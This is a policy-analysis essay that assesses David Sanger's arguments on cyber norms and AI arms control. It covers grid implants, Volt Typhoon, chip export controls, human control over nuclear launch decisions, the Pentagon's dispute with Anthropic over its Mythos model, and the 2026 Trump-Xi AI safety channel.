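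The code that the United States and Russia have placed in each other's power grids may discourage both countries from causing a blackout, since each knows the other could cause one in return. This deterrence also gives each side a reason to keep its code in place, which works against the restraint Sanger wants.

### The record to 2026

The UN has maintained the norms but has not made them more binding. In July 2025 its working group on cyber issues agreed to hand over to a permanent forum, where governments can regularly discuss the norms but which has no power to punish violations. Meanwhile, the NSA and its foreign partners again warned of Chinese campaigns to gain long-term access to critical networks, including telecommunications and military infrastructure, according to GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks*.

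The United States has hardly treated power grids as off limits either. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Donald Trump said American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas, but he didn't explain how. Sanger's wartime exception would cover such an operation only if it counts as war, and he doesn't specify in his list who decides that.

### Limits without a list

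Some American strategists think states set limits mainly by what they do to one another, and that declarations alone achieve little. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out this view in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), which Perkovich (2022) reviewed at length in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*. Goldman was a strategist at US Cyber Command, which had adopted similar ideas in 2018 under the names "persistent engagement" and "defend forward".

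According to the theory, computer networks hold enormous wealth and power but have billions of weak points, so someone always has the means and the desire to break in. Threats of military retaliation don't deter most intrusions, because a military response would be far out of proportion to the harm. States make a series of small gains before their targets can stop them. North Korea steals cryptocurrency, China copies aircraft designs, and the United States and Israel wreck centrifuges. Each target then repairs its defences and looks for gains of its own. Over time, rivals learn what the other side will tolerate, much as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

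The theorists want Washington to declare which systems are off limits under its reading of international law, and they want Cyber Command to back up those declarations by attacking the networks of states that ignore them. In their view, Biden's list changed little because he didn't visibly enforce it.

The theory explains why constant hacking has so rarely led to war, but it is less convincing about how the hacking would become more restrained. Perkovich points out that Russia, Iran and North Korea gain a lot from cyber operations and have little reason to accept American interpretations of the law. He also thinks that silent signals are too ambiguous to rely on and that leaders will eventually have to negotiate in public, a position close to Sanger's.

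Sanger's own reporting includes some evidence against the theory. Before the 2020 election, Cyber Command disabled the servers of a criminal group called TrickBot. The group reassembled and attacked American hospitals, freezing patient records and delaying cancer treatment. Sanger and Perlroth wrote that such moves "failed to deter future attacks". However, a government with more to lose than a criminal group might have reacted differently.

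Laura Brent, a former NATO cyber official, doubts that either lists or goodwill can restrain a government whose core interests are at stake. Brent (2022), in *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what's the alternative?*, gives the example of Israel, which tightened its export rules after a scandal over spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, while reportedly trading cyberattacks with Iran that hit civilians in both countries. Israel's leaders see Iran as an existential threat, so she doubts that a cyber norm could ever fully restrain them. The end of the US-Russian talks after the invasion of Ukraine fits her argument.

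Sanger defends the Geneva Conventions on the grounds that even a broken rule marks conduct as unacceptable, and the same argument applies to limits on cyberattacks. Brent would partly agree, since she wants governments to keep pursuing political norms. But she thinks they should also negotiate "technical norms", which are meant to make attacks safer on the assumption that they will happen. For example, governments might agree to test their code thoroughly and limit its ability to spread.

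She compares two spying campaigns. In the SolarWinds operation, Russia got into software that nearly 18,000 customers downloaded but chose only about 150 targets. China broke into every Microsoft Exchange email server it could and left them open to other attackers. The United States punished Russia more heavily, which did little to encourage careful methods.

Technical norms could have prevented the careless release that Sanger blames for Stuxnet's spread. But they would do almost nothing about Volt Typhoon, whose hackers were careful and selective, because an implant can follow every rule for safe design and still be meant to cut off a city's water.

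### How to tell whether a norm is working

When a government decides not to attack a hospital, outsiders have nothing to observe. If China never activates its implants, the reason might be a norm, fear of retaliation, or the lack of a war over Taiwan. Even REvil's public disappearance had three plausible explanations.

The clearest evidence that limits work would be a measurable change in behaviour. In 2015, after the theft of the American security-clearance files, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on hacking. Sanger and Barnes report that malicious Chinese activity briefly declined and that the agreement later collapsed. This modest success lasted longer than anything Biden got from his list. A drop in attacks on protected targets while attacks on others continued would be stronger evidence, because a general decline could have many causes.

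Another sign would be consequences for violators. Biden argued in Geneva that breaking norms damages a leader's standing in the world, and Russia and China do deny their attacks. But denial also helps a government avoid retaliation, so it doesn't prove that the government accepts the norm.

In *The End of Cyber Anarchy* (2021), Nye argued that cyber norms were developing at the usual pace, over decades, and noted that the first major nuclear treaties came about two decades after Hiroshima. By that standard, it is too early to call Sanger's proposal a failure. But more time won't make a promise to remove implants any easier to verify. Even with the legal right to search their own country's networks, American officials couldn't be sure they had found all of China's implants.

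## Sanger on AI weapons and AI agreements, 2018 to 2026

When Sanger discussed *The Perfect Weapon* in 2018, AI was a side issue. Fitch, summarising the book to him, said that AI would soon make cyber conflict too fast for people to step in. Sanger didn't pursue the point. He mentioned AI only when discussing Google, whose employees had objected to a small Pentagon project on drones. He said that Cold War contractors such as Lockheed Martin worked mainly for the government, whereas Google has to convince customers around the world that it isn't a pawn of Washington. He wondered whether the technology companies should spin off firms for defence work.

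By 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a subject in its own right, and Sanger began to write about it as an arms control problem.

### Chips and time

In October 2022 Joe Biden restricted sales of the most advanced computer chips to China and presented the restrictions partly as a way to help American industry. Sanger (2023) reported in a New York Times analysis the following May that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control".

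The idea relied on a bottleneck in chipmaking. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. If the Chinese military couldn't get these chips, it would take longer to develop AI-driven weapons, and Washington and other governments could use the delay to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons. Chips are also easier to control than software because somebody has to manufacture and ship them.

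Sanger presented this as the officials' theory. He himself wrote that the alarm over chatbots had made the chip limits look like "just a temporary fix". He still expected chip limits to be among many arms control plans in the next few years. He thought a new era of arms control was coming, but wrote that nobody knew what kind might work.

Chip controls are closer to nuclear export rules than to arms control in the usual sense, because China never agreed to them. Nuclear suppliers use those rules to keep centrifuge parts away from would-be bomb makers, but A.Q. Khan's network, which Sanger had investigated, got around them for years.

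The Washington Post reported that Chinese AI systems were catching up by July 2026, although the United States still seemed to have a decisive advantage in chips and data centres. The Trump administration had made it possible to sell China some less powerful chips, but an official told lawmakers that very few had been shipped. The controls on chip sales therefore seem to have held back China's hardware more than its models.

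A delay also helps only if governments use it to write rules, and the Pentagon had little interest in slowing down. Sanger's article quotes John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejecting a proposed six-month pause in developing more powerful chatbots: "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas."

### A human in the loop

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald.

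A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop has a person who supervises and can intervene. In automatic mode, Patriot missile batteries keep a human on the loop. They fire at incoming missiles by themselves while people watch and can abort.

Sullivan hoped to discuss AI limits with the other nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, starting with easier matters such as advance notice of missile tests. China was then refusing even to talk about limits on its nuclear weapons.

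### The Aspen panel

Sanger moderated a discussion of arms control the next month, on July 21, and included some of his own opinions in his questions. Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023) contains the transcript.

One of his guests, Anja Manuel, who runs the forum, described an experiment in which researchers asked an AI system to design toxic substances. Within a couple of hours it had come up with 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Seven large American AI companies had announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House that day. Sanger doubted that such promises would cover an experiment like this, since anybody with moderate skill could repeat it. He asked whether governments should regulate the companies that build large models or restrict which customers get access. He said those questions came before the question of whether treaties would make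 any sense, "which I think they probably wouldn't".

Sanger recalled spending about 15 months covering the Iran nuclear talks before the 2015 deal. He said AI was developing so quickly that "it would be ridiculous to think about a treaty process". He added that less formal agreements between governments "might be ridiculous" too, because so much of the technology was outside government hands.

"I don't think it's ridiculous at all," Manuel answered. She had already pointed out that in 1946 the United States, then ahead in nuclear technology, proposed putting some of it under UN control. The proposal failed at first, and the first real nuclear arms control treaty came in 1963. She thought the United States, now ahead in AI, should start talking to China, Russia and anyone else who would listen.

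Her precedent is a good argument for starting early, but it also shows how far weapons can spread and advance before diplomacy produces a treaty. In those 17 years, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all built nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both tested hydrogen bombs. At that pace, the first AI treaty would come in about 2040.

Manuel also argued that countries keep laws against stealing and murder even though some people break them. Sanger had defended the Geneva Conventions in much the same way, and the argument applies to a treaty on AI as much as to an informal norm on cyberattacks.

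Mark Esper, a former defence secretary, was closer to Sanger. He thought treaties were important but couldn't keep up with the technology. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, wanted to keep the existing treaties and add norms for new technologies. She cited an American-led UN resolution, supported by 155 countries, against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In February 2023 she had announced a declaration on responsible military use of AI. One of its principles, which the United States, Britain and France had already accepted, was that humans should be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

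Sanger raised a doubt about this principle in a question to Manuel, saying he understood from people at the Pentagon that they were talking about humans on the loop and not necessarily in it. Esper said a human on the loop was fine for the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, but that nuclear decisions needed a human in the loop. He also wanted AI to search the Pentagon's data, about 20 terabytes a day, for signs that an adversary was moving towards a nuclear strike.

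Sanger saw that even with a human in the loop, a president has less time to decide if an adversary uses AI to decide faster. He had described a similar danger to Fitch, that a leader who fears hackers have disabled the country's missiles may fire them early to leave time for another plan if they fail.

He then asked Jenkins how she would get an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear decisions, "and how would you verify that?" She said of the means of verification, "We're not there yet," and gave that as one reason a traditional treaty could do only so much. The State Department was paying for research into using AI and other new technologies to improve verification.

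Verifying a promise to keep a human in the loop would be much harder than counting missile silos. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software a country owns, and the country could change it after they left. Even an honest inspection would show only that the procedure requires a person's approval. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning is formally in the loop, but may not find out in time that the warning came from a faulty sensor.

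A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders also has a reason to break the promise, since it might want computers that can retaliate without them. But most leaders don't want to hand over the decision to start a nuclear war to computers, with or without a treaty. Manuel recommended starting with this rule because she thought everyone could agree on it.

### Sanger since 2023

Sanger's next book, *New Cold Wars* (2024), is about American rivalry with China and Russia. In a Stanford talk on the book, summarised in CISAC's *The New Cold Wars*, he said that "technology is now as much a weapon as any military force". He talked about China's progress in AI and America's dependence on chips made in Taiwan. The summary includes nothing on AI treaties.

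In *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) described "chaos and contradictions" across the national security agencies in the Trump administration's handling of military AI. This resembles Sanger's complaint in 2018 that the United States had powerful cyberweapons and no guiding principle. But the article is a news report by four journalists, and neither it nor the talk gives a newer position of Sanger's own on AI treaties, so his remarks from 2023 are the ones to test.

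### Who holds the technology

Sanger's doubts about treaties depend partly on how many people have the technology. In 2026 only a few companies were building the most powerful AI models, so the Trump administration could deal with them directly. In August it called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems or nuclear communications.

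The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to restrict how the military used its models, shows how concentrated the technology had become. In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, it told them they could ignore the order for now. NSA officials had argued that fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, an Anthropic model. One recently departed official told Sanger and his colleagues that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

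This is closer to the nuclear situation, with a small group in control, than Sanger suggested at Aspen. It also supports his 2018 point that Washington can't treat the technology companies like Cold War contractors.

The government's review exempts open models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and remove their safeguards, and the developers can't recall the copies. Manuel conceded at Aspen that controls that might work on the largest models wouldn't work on open ones. Sanger and colleagues reported that China might be only months away from cheaper models comparable to Mythos.

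His objection is therefore weak against an agreement on the most advanced models but strong against one on models that developers have already published. If the leading companies and their governments agreed on limits, they might gain only the months it takes open-weight models to catch up, unless they also agreed on which models nobody should publish.

### What diplomacy has produced

Sullivan's nuclear proposal made some progress. In November 2024, about 17 months after his speech, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't sign a treaty or arrange verification, and their statement left open how much a person could rely on AI before deciding. The statement was roughly the kind of declared limit Sanger had wanted for cyberattacks, applied to a single use of AI.

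AI was again on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, Campbell, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

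A channel could help in a crisis if officials use it to find out whether a dangerous act was deliberate, but it doesn't set any limits. Analysts told ABC News that the United States and China share the risk but are still competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The two steps came 22 months apart, while AI models became much more powerful within months. Sanger was largely right that negotiators can't keep up if they try to limit what models can do, because the models will change before anyone signs. But a rule about who decides to launch a nuclear weapon doesn't need rewriting every time a company releases a better model. Diplomats produced that rule in about the time Sanger spent on the Iran talks, so "ridiculous" was too strong.

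### Attack and defence

At the end of the Aspen panel, Sanger suggested that AI might help defenders before it helped attackers. He could imagine AI getting good at detecting intrusions, by spotting unusual patterns in a network, before it could design better cyberweapons. He said only that defence might benefit in some areas "for a while". His May article had quoted Tom Burt of Microsoft making a similar prediction and noted that other experts disagreed.

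By the summer of 2026, the NSA was using the AI model Mythos to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Current and former officials told Sanger and his colleagues that tests were also under way to see whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. The reporters wrote that its potential for offensive operations was already speeding up the digital arms race.

Sanger had been thinking about detecting intruders, but the NSA valued Mythos for finding flaws. Attackers and defenders can both use a newly found flaw. The attacker often has the easier job, because he needs only one unrepaired machine and the defender has to repair every affected one, which can take months in a power company or water utility.

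His idea fits the Volt Typhoon intrusions better, because a system that detects small oddities in behaviour might have caught those hackers sooner. But Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cyber defence agency, told the reporters that the problem had become more urgent because AI could also amplify attacks like these.

### The dispute over AI arms control

Some critics think governments shouldn't pursue AI arms control at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in a paper from NIPP, an American defence think tank, argue that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if rules slow everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure nobody in China obeys the rules, and compare this with Germany's conduct after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements.

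NIPP's paper also argues that both Washington and Beijing made a category error in the plans they published in July 2025. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, but the paper describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries are competing over its industrial inputs.

This is a strong argument against capping AI itself, because a model takes seconds to copy and the same model can patch one network and break into another. It's a weaker argument against banning one use of AI. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, covers substances that factories handle every day, and it works by forbidding certain purposes.

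The argument about China's motives depends on undetected cheating, because a limit that both countries kept to would slow both of them. Chips make verification somewhat easier, since large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could perhaps estimate a country's computing power, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing.

Esper told the Aspen audience that Russia was cheating on most, if not all, of its treaties with the United States. He still wanted China in New START because the reporting and inspections would give Washington information about Chinese forces. By that reasoning, an imperfect treaty can be worth having for the information alone, but only if it includes some inspection, which the agreements with China on AI so far do not.

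The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) examines the opposite approach, negotiating limits before a weapon is in wide use. Governments find it easier to give up a weapon that their generals don't yet depend on. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither had any. It was already late to protect power grids when Sanger proposed his list of forbidden targets, because American planners had built Nitro Zeus around attacking a grid. Early rules can also fail. Governments never adopted the rules on air warfare drafted in 1923.

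It's already late to limit some military uses of AI as well. Sanger and colleagues report that American defence and intelligence agencies have spent billions of dollars on AI, some of it on weapons that could work with less human control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear questions, and aims to identify measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that the two governments extend their principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. Human control would be harder to define for those threats, because a nuclear launch is a single decision by a government, whereas a biological attack could start with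 one person and an open-weight model.
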